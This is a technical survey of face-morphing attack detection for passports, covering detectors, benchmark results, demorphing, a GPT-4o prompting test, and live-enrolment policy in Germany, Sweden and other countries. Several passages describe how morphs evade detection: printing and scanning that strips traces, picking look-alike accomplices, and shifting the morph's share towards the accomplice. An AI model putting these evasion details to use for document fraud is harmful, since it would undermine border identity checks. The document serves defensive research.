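Averaging two photographs changes their texture and their noise, the small random errors that camera sensors add to each pixel. If the two photographs have independent noise of equal strength, the noise in their average is about 29% weaker because the errors partly cancel. Some detectors estimate this noise by smoothing the picture and subtracting the result from the original. Others use texture statistics, which summarise how pixels differ from their neighbours.

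Frequency methods use a Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves. Coarse waves carry the broad shapes of a face, and fine waves carry skin texture and sharp edges. Blending two photographs, or generating a face with a model, can leave too much or too little strength at some frequencies.

Newer detectors start from a large vision model already trained for another purpose, commonly CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. *R-FLoRA* (Ramachandra, 2026) leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and trains about 9 million additional ones. A filter measures abrupt changes in brightness in each small patch of the photograph, and the added weights use these measurements to adjust CLIP's description of the face. Ramachandra reports better accuracy than nine recent detectors on seven kinds of morph, including greedy diffusion morphs. *XSA-MAD* (Jin, Tokumasu and colleagues,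 2026) instead trains an image model to agree with written descriptions of what distinguishes a morph in identity, facial geometry, texture and consistency. Jin, Tokumasu and colleagues aim to capture features that all morphs share, and they report an equal error rate of 2.92% on GAN morphs.

A detector can also be trained without any morphs. One-class methods learn what genuine photographs look like and flag images that differ. SelfMAD and its successor, SelfMAD++, add simulated traces of morphing to training pictures.

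### How SRL-MAD scores a photograph

Paulo, Proença and Neves (2026), in *SRL-MAD*, combine frequency analysis with one-class training. Their detector reduces a photograph to one number in five steps.

1. It resizes the photograph to 500 by 500 pixels, applies a Fourier transform and takes the logarithm of each wave's strength.
2. In natural images, strength falls with frequency along a fairly regular curve. The software fits such a curve to this photograph and subtracts it. If the curve predicts 3.0 at some frequency and the measured value is 3.4, the remainder is 0.4.
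3. It arranges the remainders in concentric rings, from coarse waves at the centre to fine ones at the edge. Earlier methods averaged each ring, which discards differences between directions. SRL-MAD combines the values in each ring with learned weights.
4. It groups the rings into low, middle and high frequencies and computes one weighted sum for each group.
5. A small network compresses these three sums into a single number, which is the detector's score. A second network tries to reconstruct the rings from it.

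Training adjusts all the weights to make the reconstruction accurate on genuine faces, by minimising

‖x̂ − x‖² + mean of (X̂ − X)²

Here x is the list of ring summaries from step 3, X is the full set of values in the rings, and x̂ and X̂ are their reconstructions. The second term prevents a trivial solution in which the summaries carry no information.

This objective includes no morphs, and it doesn't require genuine photographs to receive similar scores. The method works only if the number that best describes how genuine spectra vary also happens to shift when somebody makes a morph. Paulo and colleagues used a standard training collection called SMDD, whose "genuine" faces were themselves synthetic, produced by StyleGAN2.

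The shift does seem to happen for most morphs. The equal error rate averaged 4.8% over nine test sets. The table gives results for six of those sets and includes two other detectors trained on the same collection. MADation adapts CLIP using SMDD's morphs, which are landmark blends made with the program OpenCV.

| Test photographs and morphs | MADation | SRL-MAD | SelfMAD++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FERET, FaceMorpher blends | 7.1% | 16.5% | 0.4% |
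| FERET, OpenCV blends | 15.0% | 5.5% | 0.4% |
| FERET, StyleGAN2 morphs | 21.7% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| London portraits, FaceMorpher blends | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| London portraits, OpenCV blends | 1.5% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| London portraits, AMSL blends | 27.9% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

MADation's error on OpenCV blends, the kind in its training data, was ten times higher for FERET photographs than for the London portraits. A detector therefore has to generalize to new cameras and lighting as well as to new morphing methods. SRL-MAD also had a higher error on FERET for FaceMorpher morphs, but for StyleGAN2 morphs its error was 1.9% on FERET and 13.0% on the London portraits. The low FERET figure doesn't fit the explanation that a model accepts StyleGAN2 morphs because it learned what is normal from StyleGAN2 faces.

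SRL-MAD and SelfMAD++ both separated a set of diffusion morphs from genuine photographs without error, which is encouraging because neither had trained on diffusion images. However, a difference in resolution can also produce a perfect score. If a generator's images are smaller than the photographs and have to be enlarged for the test, a detector could identify them by their missing fine detail alone, and an attacker could correct that.

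SelfMAD++ was the most accurate of the three, with an average error of about 1% over the nine sets. Training on simulated traces may work better than modelling genuine faces alone because the detector learns to recognize changes that morphing causes, without being limited to one morphing program.

### Training on one kind of morph and testing on another

Blasingame and Liu tested generalization directly in *Greedy-DiM*. They trained the same image classifier separately on each of three kinds of morph, each time with genuine London portraits. They then tested each version on portraits and pairs of people held out of its training. The table gives equal error rates.

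| Morphs tested | Trained on OpenCV blends | Trained on MIPGAN-II | Trained on DiM |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCV blends | 1.0% | 50.5% | 39.7% |
| FaceMorpher blends | 31.9% | 82.8% | 44.6% |
| MIPGAN-II | 26.5% | 3.9% | 52.9% |
| DiM (plain diffusion) | 82.8% | 54.9% | 1.0% |
| Morph-PIPE | 82.4% | 54.9% | 1.0% |
| Greedy-DiM-S | 52.9% | 36.8% | 6.4% |
| Greedy-DiM\* | 37.8% | 34.3% | 17.2% |

Random guessing gives an equal error rate of 50%. The detector trained on blends did much worse than that on plain diffusion morphs because it scored most of them as more genuine than real photographs. It had presumably learned to detect something like double edges or disturbed texture, which diffusion morphs have less of than camera images do. Reversing its scores would cut the error to about 17%, but the reversed detector would accept nearly every blend as genuine.

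Optimising the morphs against ArcFace had opposite effects on the two detectors. The detector trained on plain diffusion morphs had an error rate of 1.0% on plain morphs and 17.2% on optimised ones, so optimisation must have removed or covered some of the traces it used. The error rate of the detector trained on blends fell from 82.8% to 37.8%. If optimisation had only hidden traces, that rate might have moved towards 50%, but it would not have fallen well below. The optimised pictures evidently contain something that this detector uses to identify morphs.

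The film-like grain in Greedy-DiM\*'s pictures may be part of the added trace. It cannot be all of it, because the morphs from Greedy-DiM-S, which only chooses blends, had already lowered the blend detector's error to 52.9%. Blasingame and Liu saw blending flaws outside the face in the Greedy-DiM-S morphs, and the detector may have responded to those.

The lost trace may be the bright red patches that all the diffusion methods in the comparison except Greedy-DiM\* left on the face where colour values ran out of range. A detector trained on DiM could have learned to rely on these patches, and it would then do worse on morphs without them, whether or not optimisation concealed anything else. Using fewer generation steps is a less likely cause, because Fast-DiM, a variant of DiM that takes half as many steps, raised the error only to 2.9%.

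Optimisation therefore appears to replace some traces with others. Training a detector on Greedy-DiM\*'s own morphs would show how detectable the new traces are, but the comparison doesn't include such a detector. The optimised morphs still contained traces, since all three detectors did better than guessing on them.

A passport office has to keep false alarms rare. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the detector trained on plain diffusion morphs missed 1.0% of plain morphs and 56.4% of optimised ones. The detector trained on blends missed all of the plain morphs and 93.6% of the optimised ones, so its apparent improvement has almost no practical value. These figures are rough because the benchmark has only 204 genuine photographs, so a 1% false alarm rate is about two photographs.

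### NIST's tests since 2019

NIST tests detectors on morphs that it keeps from developers. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020) found that single-image detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs at a false alarm rate of 1%. The exception was a detector from the University of Bologna, which missed only 5% of morphs made with the university's own techniques, which its developers knew well.

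Detectors improved slowly on the hardest set, 323 morphs made by hand with commercial tools. In the 2022 talk, Ngan and colleagues reported that the best single-image detector missed all of these morphs in 2019, 98.5% in 2021 and 95.4% in 2022. They set the false alarm rate at 1%, using more than a million genuine photographs. A detector from West Virginia University missed roughly 10% to 40% of some other kinds of morph, but 97.5% of the handmade ones.

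By August 2025 the best results were much better. According to NIST, single-image detectors could find up to 100% of morphs at a 1% false alarm rate if they had been trained on examples from the same morphing software. With unfamiliar software, the share they found could fall to well below 40%. Accuracy varies less between types of morph for detectors that also use a trusted photograph.

NIST has since added morphs from two diffusion methods to its tests. According to Biometric Update, Mei Ngan reported in May 2026 that generalizing to new kinds of morph was still a challenge for single-image detectors. NIST has also made the evaluation more demanding by summarising detectors' miss rates at a false alarm rate of 0.3%.

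The iMARS project reached a more favourable conclusion. Its partners submitted 34 single-image detectors to benchmarks run by the University of Bologna, and Biometric Update reports that they met the project's target on every benchmark: a miss rate of at most 10% with a false alarm rate below 8%. This is consistent with NIST's figures, because the target allowed nearly eight times as many false alarms as NIST's 1% setting. Ngan and colleagues also saw far fewer misses in 2020 when they allowed 10% false alarms. But with a false alarm rate of 8%, an office with 10,000 applications a day would have to investigate 800 honest applicants to find a handful of morphs.

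### What printing and scanning remove

Most of these results come from image files that went straight from the morphing software to the detector. When an office scans a printed photograph, the printer has already turned smooth colours into ink dots, the paper scatters light, and the scanner adds noise. All of this alters the fine detail that detectors measure.

In *Printed and Scanned*, Paulo and colleagues measured the damage by printing and scanning 204 genuine photographs and 5,483 morphs from six methods. They ran eight detectors, without retraining them, on both the original files and the scans. The average equal error rate rose from 11.00% on the files to 41.85% on the scans, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Scanning at 600 dots per inch instead of 300 made little difference, which suggests that printing had already removed most of the information. A second scanner gave a similar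 result.

The frequency-based detector FD-MAD had an error of 5.10% on files and 77.51% on scans, so it tended to rate morphs as more genuine than real photographs once they had been printed and scanned. SRL-MAD, from the same research group, was not among the eight. It also relies on deviations from a smooth frequency curve, so it would need the same test before anyone used it on scanned photographs.

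Equal error rates understate the problem because they assume that someone resets the threshold for scanned pictures. An office that kept its old threshold could get many false alarms. Ngan and colleagues saw this in 2020, when most detectors flagged nearly all scanned photographs, genuine or not. Bologna's detector instead missed more morphs after scanning. NIST reported that the detector's miss rate rose by 49%, probably meaning percentage points, on morphs it had detected very well as digital files.

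The recognisers were much less affected. Paulo and colleagues found that the scanned morphs were still highly effective against four face recognition systems. Recognisers have to work with poor pictures, so they rely mainly on features that survive printing, whereas the traces of morphing are often finer. An attacker who submits a printed photograph can therefore remove those traces and still get a match.

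The experiment differs from real practice in ways that could bias the results in either direction. The prints measured 70 by 100 millimetres, about four times the area of a passport photograph, so they could hold more detail. They also came from an office laser printer, which might degrade the images more than a photo laboratory would. Earlier work has shown that training on real or simulated scans makes detectors more robust. Ramachandra tested only digital files, because making good scans on that scale would be slow and expensive and because many countries now accept only digital photographs. His results apply much more to those countries than to those that still scan prints.

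Documents have limited room for an image, and compressing a photograph to fit can also make detection less reliable. Marriott (2025), in *Robustness of Morphing Attack Detection to Compression*, tested an IDEMIA detector on increasingly small files. Light compression did not make morphs harder to detect, and the detector tolerated files down to about 20 kilobytes for a tightly cropped face. Below that, false alarms increased. Retraining the detector on images of only 1.1 kilobytes, small enough for a printed code, improved its performance on them, but it still did far worse than on uncompressed images, since a detector can learn to use only the traces of morphing that compression leaves. Marriott advises using such codes only for photographs that an authority has captured securely.

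### What retraining buys

The usual response to a new kind of morph is to collect examples and add them to the detector's training data. Biometric Update reports that Kiran Raja of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology recommended this for diffusion morphs at the May 2026 workshop. It worked well in Blasingame and Liu's comparison, where the detector trained on plain diffusion morphs erred on only 1% of them.

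The benefit extended to closely related attacks, such as Morph-PIPE and Fast-DiM, but much less to Greedy-DiM\*, even though it used the same pretrained diffusion model. Retraining therefore protects until attackers change their method enough, and nobody has measured how long that takes in practice. In the research literature it took about a year, from DiM in 2023 to Greedy-DiM in 2024.

Retraining a detector can help catch morphs that have already been accepted, because an authority that keeps the submitted photographs can run the improved detector on them later. A passport can remain valid for ten years, so a morph that passed in 2023 could still be caught in 2026, before the passport expires. Developers eventually need examples of the attack, which are easy to obtain for published software but hard to obtain for private tools and careful retouching by hand.

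Updating a detector can also make it less accurate on older material. At the same workshop, Guido Borghi of the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia warned that models which keep learning from new data are prone to this problem, known as catastrophic forgetting. Developers can limit it by training on old and new examples together, but privacy rules may prevent them from keeping passport photographs for that purpose. Borghi proposed that several organisations train a model in turn, each deleting its data before passing the updated model on.

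Simulated traces and one-class training are meant to avoid this dependence on examples, and they do better on several unfamiliar kinds of morph than most detectors trained on specific attacks. However, SelfMAD++, one of these methods, was among the eight detectors in the print-and-scan experiment, where the average error nearly quadrupled. A method that generalizes across morphing programs can still fail when the way applicants submit their photos changes.

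None of these benchmarks includes an attacker who searches against the detector. Blasingame and Liu mention adding detectability to the search objective as future work. A single-image detector is also a learned judge, so a search could try to change its score. Greedy-DiM\* lowered one detector's accuracy even without using its score.

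## Detecting a morph with a second, trusted photograph

A border gate photographs each traveller on the spot, so nobody could have edited that picture beforehand. Two-image detection (D-MAD) compares it with the passport photograph. The software can then look for anything in the passport photograph that the traveller's face does not account for, as well as for traces of blending.

Some of this evidence is hard for an attacker to remove. A better morphing method can leave fewer double edges or different noise, but the morph still has to match two people. Even a perfect morph of two people with perpendicular embeddings scores only 0.71 against each. Two-image detectors perform more evenly across morphing methods, and Ngan and Grother give a similar reason. Developers usually build these detectors on face recognition technology, so the detectors depend more on identity than on the artefacts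 of one morphing program.

### Comparing the two embeddings

*Morphing Attack Detection* (Raja, Ferrara and colleagues, 2020) gives the general principle that the smaller the difference between the two images, the more likely the passport photograph is genuine. The simplest detector computes the cosine similarity between the two images' embeddings and flags low values. A gate already computes this score, so the detector is only a recogniser with a stricter threshold, and it also stops honest travellers whose scores have fallen for other reasons.

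With good photographs, that rarely happens. *Face Re-morphing* (Jin, Nishigaki and Ohki, 2026) measured the plain comparison with four recognisers. The equal error rate averaged 0.43% on morphs of the London portraits, but 11% on FEI Morph Version 2, a harder collection made with seven morphing methods.

In 2020 Scherhag and colleagues published a detector that subtracts one embedding from the other and gives a trained classifier the whole list of differences instead of a single number. In principle, the classifier could learn that ageing moves an embedding in different directions than blending in a second face does. But the published results that Jin and colleagues collected show the same weakness, with an equal error rate of 0.1% on one set of London-portrait morphs and 12.8% on an earlier version of FEI Morph.

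### Demorphing

Demorphing subtracts the live person's share from the passport photograph and checks whether the remaining face is still theirs. In a plain blend, each pixel is a weighted average of the two source pictures. Suppose a point on the cheek has a brightness of 100 in the accomplice's picture and 180 in the wanted person's, so an equal morph has 140 there. When the wanted person comes to the gate, the software assumes a half share and computes 2 × 140 − 180 = 100, the accomplice's value. With a genuine passport photograph, the point would be 180 in both the photograph and the live image, and the result would be 2 × 180 − 180 = 180, the traveller's own value. A recogniser then compares the resulting face with the live image, and a low score suggests that the passport photograph contains a second person.

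For a passport photograph M, a live image L and an assumed share α, the formula is

(M − αL) / (1 − α)

One practical weakness is that the live image never has quite the same lighting as the photograph used for the morph. If the gate's lamps add 20 to the brightness, the calculation gives 80 instead of 100, and a genuine photograph comes out at 160 instead of 180. The formula multiplies such differences by α/(1 − α), which is 1 when α is 50% but 2.3 when α is 70%.

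The software also isn't given the true share. In *Face Morphing Attack Detection Using Similarity Score Patterns*, Hoang, Islam and Ahn (2025) therefore try several values and classify the resulting pattern of similarity scores.

Later systems do the subtraction inside an image generator. *Enhancing Single-Image Facial Demorphing using Multimodal Large Language Models* (Shukla and Ross, 2026) traces the development from pixel arithmetic to GANs, autoencoders and diffusion models. One of these systems encodes both photographs, subtracts the traveller's encoding from the passport photograph's, and generates a face from the remainder. A generator is less likely than pixel arithmetic to turn a lighting difference into a distorted face, but it may reproduce a genuine face badly, and the detector can mistake that error for a second person.

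In *StyleDemorpher*, Ismayilov, Spreeuwers and Batskos tried to limit this error with an encoder designed to preserve identity in StyleGAN2, but they trained their demorphing network only on morphs, and it did less well on genuine photographs. SFDemorpher, a 2026 system that also uses StyleGAN, is trained on both. It separates the two faces in the generator's layer-by-layer code and in a larger set of internal features, which keep more of the detail that identifies a person.

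Some researchers try to recover both faces without a trusted photograph. This is much harder, because many pairs of faces could have produced the same morph. Success is also harder to measure. In *Metric for Evaluating Performance of Reference-Free Demorphing Methods* (Shukla and Ross, 2025), a program that returned the morph twice got a perfect score on a standard measure, because a morph matches both of its contributors. A useful test must also require the two recovered faces to differ from each other. NIST has added a demorphing track to its evaluation.

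### Re-morphing

Jin, Nishigaki and Ohki's method, from August 2026, adds more of the traveller to the passport photograph instead of taking the traveller out. The software blends the passport photograph and the live image in equal parts, then computes

Δs = cos(live, blend) − cos(live, passport)

Blending two pictures of the same person should change little, so Δs should be near zero for a genuine passport. If the passport contains a morph, the blend contains more of the traveller than the morph does, so it should be closer to the live image and Δs should be positive.

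This reasoning is incomplete, because in the ideal case the extra step adds no information. If the blend's embedding lay exactly halfway between the other two, which are an angle φ apart, Δs would equal cos(φ/2) − cos φ, which depends only on the plain similarity score. A balanced morph of two faces with perpendicular embeddings has φ = 45° and gives 0.924 − 0.707 = 0.217, and a genuine photograph old enough to score 0.707 would give the same value. Any improvement must come from how the embeddings of real blends deviate from the midpoint. Perhaps a poor live image lowers both similarity scores, and subtracting one from the other cancels part of the effect.

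The measured improvement is modest. The table gives equal error rates averaged over the four recognisers.

| Detection score | London portraits | FEI Morph, wanted person live | FEI Morph, accomplice live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison | 0.43% | 1.7% | 15% |
| Re-morphing with landmark blends | 0.10% | 1.2% | 12% |
| Re-morphing with a diffusion model | 0.70% | 1.1% | 11% |
| Re-morphing with StyleGAN2 | 6.8% | 4.5% | 24% |

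StyleGAN2 made detection worse than the plain comparison, probably because it changes the faces it tries to reproduce. The small differences in the first column mean little, since the London set has only 102 genuine comparisons, so a single false alarm is about 1%. All the pictures were digital files. Recognisers still match morphs well after printing and scanning, so a method that relies on identity may work better on scans than one that looks for fine traces. Jin and colleagues leave that test to future work.

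### When the accomplice is the live person

Every method in the table did several times worse on FEI Morph when the live image showed the accomplice. Some of these morphs contain equal shares of the two people, and the others contain only 30% of the wanted person. If a 30% share carried over to the embeddings and the two people had a cosine of 0.2, the morph would score 0.54 against the wanted person and 0.93 against the accomplice, which is what one would expect from a good genuine photograph. Demorphing has the same difficulty, because removing a half share of the accomplice from such a morph leaves a face that is still 40% accomplice.

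The gap is wider at strict settings. When the threshold was set to miss only 1% of morphs, re-morphing with landmark blends wrongly flagged 3.7% of genuine photographs in the test with the wanted person and 56% in the test with the accomplice.

This is mainly a problem for passport offices, where the accomplice applies and any earlier photographs on file under that name are normally the accomplice's. At the gate, the more dangerous traveller is also easier to detect. If an attacker shifts the morph towards the accomplice to get it past the passport office, it becomes easier to detect at the gate.

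SFDemorpher has made the most progress on the accomplice case. Wizwand's *Differential Morphing Attack Detection on FEI Morph Criminal Restoration V2* (2026), a page that collects benchmark results, lists these figures for tests in which the accomplice is the live person.

| Detector | Equal error rate | False alarms at 10% misses | False alarms at 1% misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFDemorpher | 5.33% | 2.25% | 21% |
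| ACIdA | 10.5% | 11% | 33.75% |
| AdaFace | 11.88% | 16% | 45.25% |

The equal error rate is about half that of the next best detector. Even so, an office that could accept false alarms for only 1% of applicants would miss more than a tenth of these morphs. Error rates also depend heavily on the test set. Wizwand's *Differential Morphing Attack Detection on HNU-FM* (2026) gives equal error rates of 0.27% for SFDemorpher and 0.74% for AdaFace on another collection, so testing on that collection alone would have made the problem look almost solved.

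### Ageing, lighting and look-alikes

Ageing makes genuine photographs harder to tell from morphs because it lowers their scores. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4A* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2022), genuine photographs taken five to ten years apart scored lower and overlapped more with morphs than those taken less than five years apart. Passports commonly last five to ten years. Plastic surgery can have the same effect as ageing. *Challenges for Face Recognition* (Busch, 2025) also lists pose, lighting and expression among the critical factors.

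A second live picture can rule out bad lighting as the cause of a low score. When the software flags a traveller, Ngan and Grother advise taking a new, high-quality photograph and comparing all three images. The new picture should match the first gate picture best, since both were taken the same day, and should match the passport better than the first one did. If the new picture's score against the passport is still far below what is normal for one person, and the passport is much less than ten years old, the passport photograph may be a morph. Officers can also look for a mole, scar or ear shape that appears in only one picture, though surgery or make-up may explain the difference.

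Look-alikes cause the opposite problem, because a morph of two similar people loses little similarity to either. If the contributors' embeddings have a cosine of 0.9, their midpoint scores 0.97 against both. Demorphing then leaves a face that the recogniser may accept as the traveller. Identical twins, about 0.75% of US newborns by Busch's figures, are an extreme case, but they hardly need a morph because recognisers already confuse their ordinary photographs. The greater risk is an attacker who uses a recogniser to find an accomplice with a similar face.

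### Asking a language model to compare the pictures

In *Validation-Guided Prompt Selection for Differential Morphing Attack Detection*, Ramachandra and Li (2026) tested GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024, without training it on morphs. They gave it a trusted photograph and a document photograph and asked whether the second was a morph. GPT-4o also wrote 50 candidate prompts, which the researchers tried on pictures of ten people and ranked with a formula that gave missed morphs three times the weight of false alarms.

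They then tested the selected prompt on 40 other people, with one genuine pair and three morphs for each. They asked about every pair three times and counted it as an attack if any of the three answers was "attack". A prompt written by hand missed 84 of the 120 morphs, or 70%, while the selected prompt missed 23, or 19.17%. Neither prompt produced a false alarm on the 40 genuine pairs, but 40 pairs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of several per cent. In a separate run, GPT-4o revised its own prompts using the validation results, but the revised prompt missed 31.67% of the morphs.

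The prompt's wording clearly mattered, but the second photograph may have been unnecessary. The best prompt directed the model to "unnatural transitions, blending artefacts, and texture inconsistencies", which are all visible in the document photograph alone. Ramachandra and Li did not repeat the test without the trusted photograph, so much of the success could be single-image detection. The errors also depended on the morphing method, as they often do in single-image detection. All 23 missed morphs were landmark blends, while the model caught every MIPGAN and Morph-PIPE morph. A simple comparison of embeddings from ViT, a general image model, missed 25% of the morphs, also with no false alarms.

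### What a 72% detection rate means at a border

Biometric Update reports that at a May 2026 workshop, Mei Ngan of NIST described a leading two-image detector that would catch about 72% of morphs while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine photographs. If a million travellers passed through the gates and 100 of them carried morphs, the detector would catch about 72 of the morphs and wrongly flag about 10,000 genuine travellers.

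| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 morphs | 72 | 28 |
| 999,900 genuine photographs | about 10,000 | about 989,900 |

About one flag in 140 would be a morph. If each check took ten minutes, officers would spend nearly 1,700 hours finding 72 morphs. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 14,000 for half the flags to be morphs at the same detection rate. The assumed 100 morphs could be far too high or too low. With ten morphs per million, the detector would find about seven and still flag 10,000 honest people.

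Ngan thinks the best detectors are very close to being useful in practice, and suggested running them "behind the scenes" and investigating later whether the flagged photographs were morphs. A false alarm would then take up an investigator's time but wouldn't delay a traveller, and the agency could start with the highest-scoring photographs. The agency would also learn its false alarm rate and get a first estimate of how common morphs are, which is hard to get without detection software. But a wanted person would already have crossed the border by the time anyone looked, although the authorities could still cancel the passport.

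Using the detector at the gate would add its false alarms to the existing false rejections. Ngan and Grother describe two ways to offset this. The operator could loosen the face recogniser slightly, though this would let in more ordinary impostors, or it could skip morph detection for passports from countries known to use live enrolment.

### Searching a database of earlier photographs

A passport office can also compare an application photograph with every photograph it already holds. Many offices have the software for this because they use it to find people applying under two names. When someone renews a passport, a genuine photograph should match that person's earlier picture very strongly and everyone else's weakly. A morph should match the applicant's earlier picture less strongly than usual. If the other person in the morph is in the database, the search should return two people with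 fairly high scores.

Ngan and colleagues tested this on eight search algorithms, using databases covering 1.6 million people. For each algorithm, they trained a small neural network to recognise morphs from the two highest scores in a search. The table shows the share of morphs detected with the best algorithm in each situation.

| Earlier photographs in the database | Detected at 0.1% false alarms | Detected at 1% false alarms |
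|---|---|---|
| One of the applicant | 65% | 77% |
| One of each contributor | 74% | 92% |
| Several of the applicant, or of both | 83% | about 98% |
| None of either contributor | 0.2% | not reported |

Several earlier photographs help because a genuine renewal then produces two very high scores, while a morph produces two reduced ones. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the best results beat many of the conventional two-image detectors that NIST had tested by 2022. But with one earlier photograph of the applicant, detection at the same false alarm rate ranged from 65% with the best algorithm to 6% with the worst.

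The test used only equal blends from one morphing program, and the networks trained on morphs of the same kind. A morph that mostly resembles the applicant would probably be harder to detect, since its score against the earlier picture would be closer to normal. But Ngan and colleagues kept only morphs that had fooled every one of several recognisers, so the test did not include weak morphs.

For a first-time applicant, the search has no earlier photograph of that person to compare with the new one. A detection rate of 0.2% at a false alarm rate of 0.1% is practically useless. The experiment did not cover cases where the wanted person already has a photograph on file. The accomplice's first application may then return that person as an unexpected match, but that match would be easy to mistake for a chance resemblance. Even at one false match per 100,000 comparisons, a search of 1.6 million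 photographs returns about 16 strangers.

The method also assumes that the earlier photographs are genuine. If a morph of the same two people got into the database ten years ago, a new morph may match it strongly, and the renewal will look normal.

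## Changing how passport photographs are taken and checked

A detector has to assess whatever photograph the applicant submits, and an attacker can keep improving that photograph beforehand. Under live enrolment, the authority takes the photograph itself. An attacker can still make a morph that matches two people, but the passport will contain an ordinary photograph of whoever came to the counter. Live enrolment works equally well against old and new morphing methods. Ngan and Grother rank keeping morphs out of the system among the most effective defences, and suggest detection software for agencies that can't do so.

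### Who controls the image

| Arrangement | Who takes the picture | How it reaches the office | Who could introduce a morph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph | a photographer, a booth or the applicant | the applicant brings it | the applicant |
| Applicant's upload | anyone | the applicant sends a file | the applicant |
| Certified photographer | the photographer | the photographer sends it through an encrypted service | a dishonest photographer, or someone using their login |
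| Supervised booth | a machine at the office | the machine passes it to staff | someone who deceives or tampers with the machine |
| Office counter | an official | it stays in the authority's system | a dishonest or careless official |

Uploading a photograph preserves detail that printing and scanning would lose, which helps a detector, but the applicant still controls the image. *Live Enrollment for Identity Documents in Europe* (Kalvet, Karlzén and colleagues, 2018) describes how Estonia accepted an image file inside an electronically signed application. The signature identifies the sender and would reveal later changes to the file, but it doesn't prevent an applicant from submitting a morph.

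Germany lets photographers send the picture directly to the office. According to an interior ministry leaflet, Stadt Dresden's *Neue Regelungen ab Mai 2025 für Fotodienstleistende zur Lichtbildaufnahme für Ausweisdokument*, the photographer uploads the picture, encrypted, to a certified cloud service and gives the applicant a printed code. The office uses the code to download the picture, so the applicant never has a chance to replace the file. However, encryption protects the picture only once the photographer has uploaded it, so the office has to trust the photographer instead of the applicant. An attacker would need help from only one photo business, and heise online's *Digital photos only* reports that more than 3,200 had registered by the time the rule began.

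Many German offices have a booth called PointID, made by the state-owned printer Bundesdruckerei. Biometric Update's *EAB examines biometric enrollment integrity protections against face morphing* reports that the booth records a one-second video of up to 30 images and selects the best one. According to Bundesdruckerei's *Sicheres und nutzerfreundliches Erfassen biometrischer Daten in einem System*, it also captures fingerprints and a signature, and staff then transfer all three to the application. The German city of Siegen says its office terminal gives applicants neither a print nor a copy of the file.

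An applicant at a booth can still control what is in front of the camera, so the booth needs presentation attack detection, which is software that recognises a screen, print or mask held up to the lens. German offices must also keep the devices in view at all times. At a workshop covered by Biometric Update, a manufacturer said this requirement ruled out many lobbies and waiting areas. Ngan and Grother trust unattended booths less than attended capture, and advise protecting the hardware cryptographically so that nobody can tamper with it or upload another image.

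In Sweden, an official takes the passport photograph at the counter. According to Kalvet and colleagues, the applicant shows identification, and the official photographs them, compares the result with any earlier passport photographs and scans both index fingers. The applicant cannot have a copy of the picture. When they collect the passport, an official compares their face with the image on the chip, which gives the authority another chance to notice a wrong photograph.

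### National rules

Since 1 May 2025, applicants for German passports, identity cards and electronic residence permits have needed a digital photograph, taken at the office where they apply or by a registered photographer. Offices could still accept paper photographs in exceptional cases until 31 July. The German interior ministry still provides a template for judging paper photographs, for documents the rule doesn't cover and for unusual situations.

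Germany's federal government proposed this change in its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Sicherheit im Pass-, Ausweis- und ausländerrechtlichen* (2020). It argued that nobody could reliably check a photograph for morphing, especially after printing and scanning. It considered allowing only photographs taken at the office, which it thought would be the most secure option, but rejected this because of the economic effect on photo shops.

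Germany therefore has a mixed system. The federal government's reply to questions from Green members of parliament, *Auswirkungen der verpflichtenden Nutzung von elektronischen Lichtbildern im Passwesen und dem PointID-System* (Bundesregierung, 2026), reports that about 4,950 of some 6,500 offices had PointID devices. Photographers supplied about 40% of pictures through the cloud, and 68% of all pictures came from sources other than PointID. These figures imply that PointID supplied about 32% and other equipment about 28%.

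Sweden and Norway have used live enrolment since 2005 and Kosovo since 2008. Busch (2022) still listed Sweden and Norway in the slides *Face Image Morphing*, and said Finland was working on a system in which photo studios would digitally sign pictures and send them to the passport office.

Applicants in other countries have kept more control over their photographs. In March 2024 France required applicants to use a photograph from a qualified professional or an approved booth, according to Service-Public's *What photo to provide for an identity document (passport, identity card...)?*. Britain and New Zealand have accepted uploaded photographs, and in 2018 Estonia offered live capture alongside printed and emailed photographs. Any of these rules may have changed since.

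The EU has mostly encouraged live enrolment rather than required it. Busch quotes a 2019 regulation on identity cards, under which "Member States could consider" this approach. The phrase is in a recital, which explains the law but imposes no duty, and the regulation doesn't cover passports. A presentation published by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO, 2025) recommends replacing printed images with supervised digital capture, and advises against enrolment on mobile phones until the technology is mature and secure.

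### Costs and objections

Under the German bill, about 9,500 devices, enough for nearly every office, would cost an estimated 171 million euros over five years. The government planned to recover this through a six-euro fee, assuming that half of the 57 million documents issued in that period would use a photograph taken at the office. By comparison, the EU had spent about 20 million euros on three research projects on morphing, according to Uwe Seidel of the German Federal Criminal Police Office.

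The ministry later decided that the fee should pay for the offices' work instead. In *Verordnung zur Entlastung der Bundespolizei und der Verwaltung* (2025), the Bundesrat, the upper house of parliament, complained that the ministry had not disclosed how it calculated its fees, despite promising to. Opposition members also asked whether people who use a photographer help pay for office equipment through the price of their documents. The federal government did not answer yes or no, but its breakdown of the identity card's price includes 7.46 euros for infrastructure, part of which is for capturing biometric data. The government argued that people who bring a photographer's picture still use the office's fingerprint equipment, and that parliament wanted every municipality to be able to offer photographs.

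Photographers object because they lose business. German studios usually charge between 10 and 30 euros, and their professional association called the new rules a massive intervention in the market. The government replied that the law ties the office's fee to its costs, regardless of what competitors charge, and that studios offer a fuller service. In Sweden, photographers complained that live enrolment ignored portrait artistry and applicants' comfort, but the authorities kept it. Kalvet and colleagues report that photographers had proposed certification as an alternative, which is close to what Germany later adopted. Certification protects part of their trade, but the authority has to trust more people.

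Small children and some disabled people can find the equipment hard to use. PointID suits people between 1.20 and 2.10 metres tall, and some municipalities sent children under six to a photographer. The government said a raised seat or a parent's help makes the device usable for smaller people, and that the manufacturer has made improvements for infants. Families depend on a nearby photographer if an office has no camera. The interior ministry advised such offices to keep equipment for emergencies or make arrangements with a neighbouring municipality. Norway and Sweden have considered taking mobile equipment to people who cannot travel, and both use curtains for applicants who cannot show their faces in public for religious reasons.

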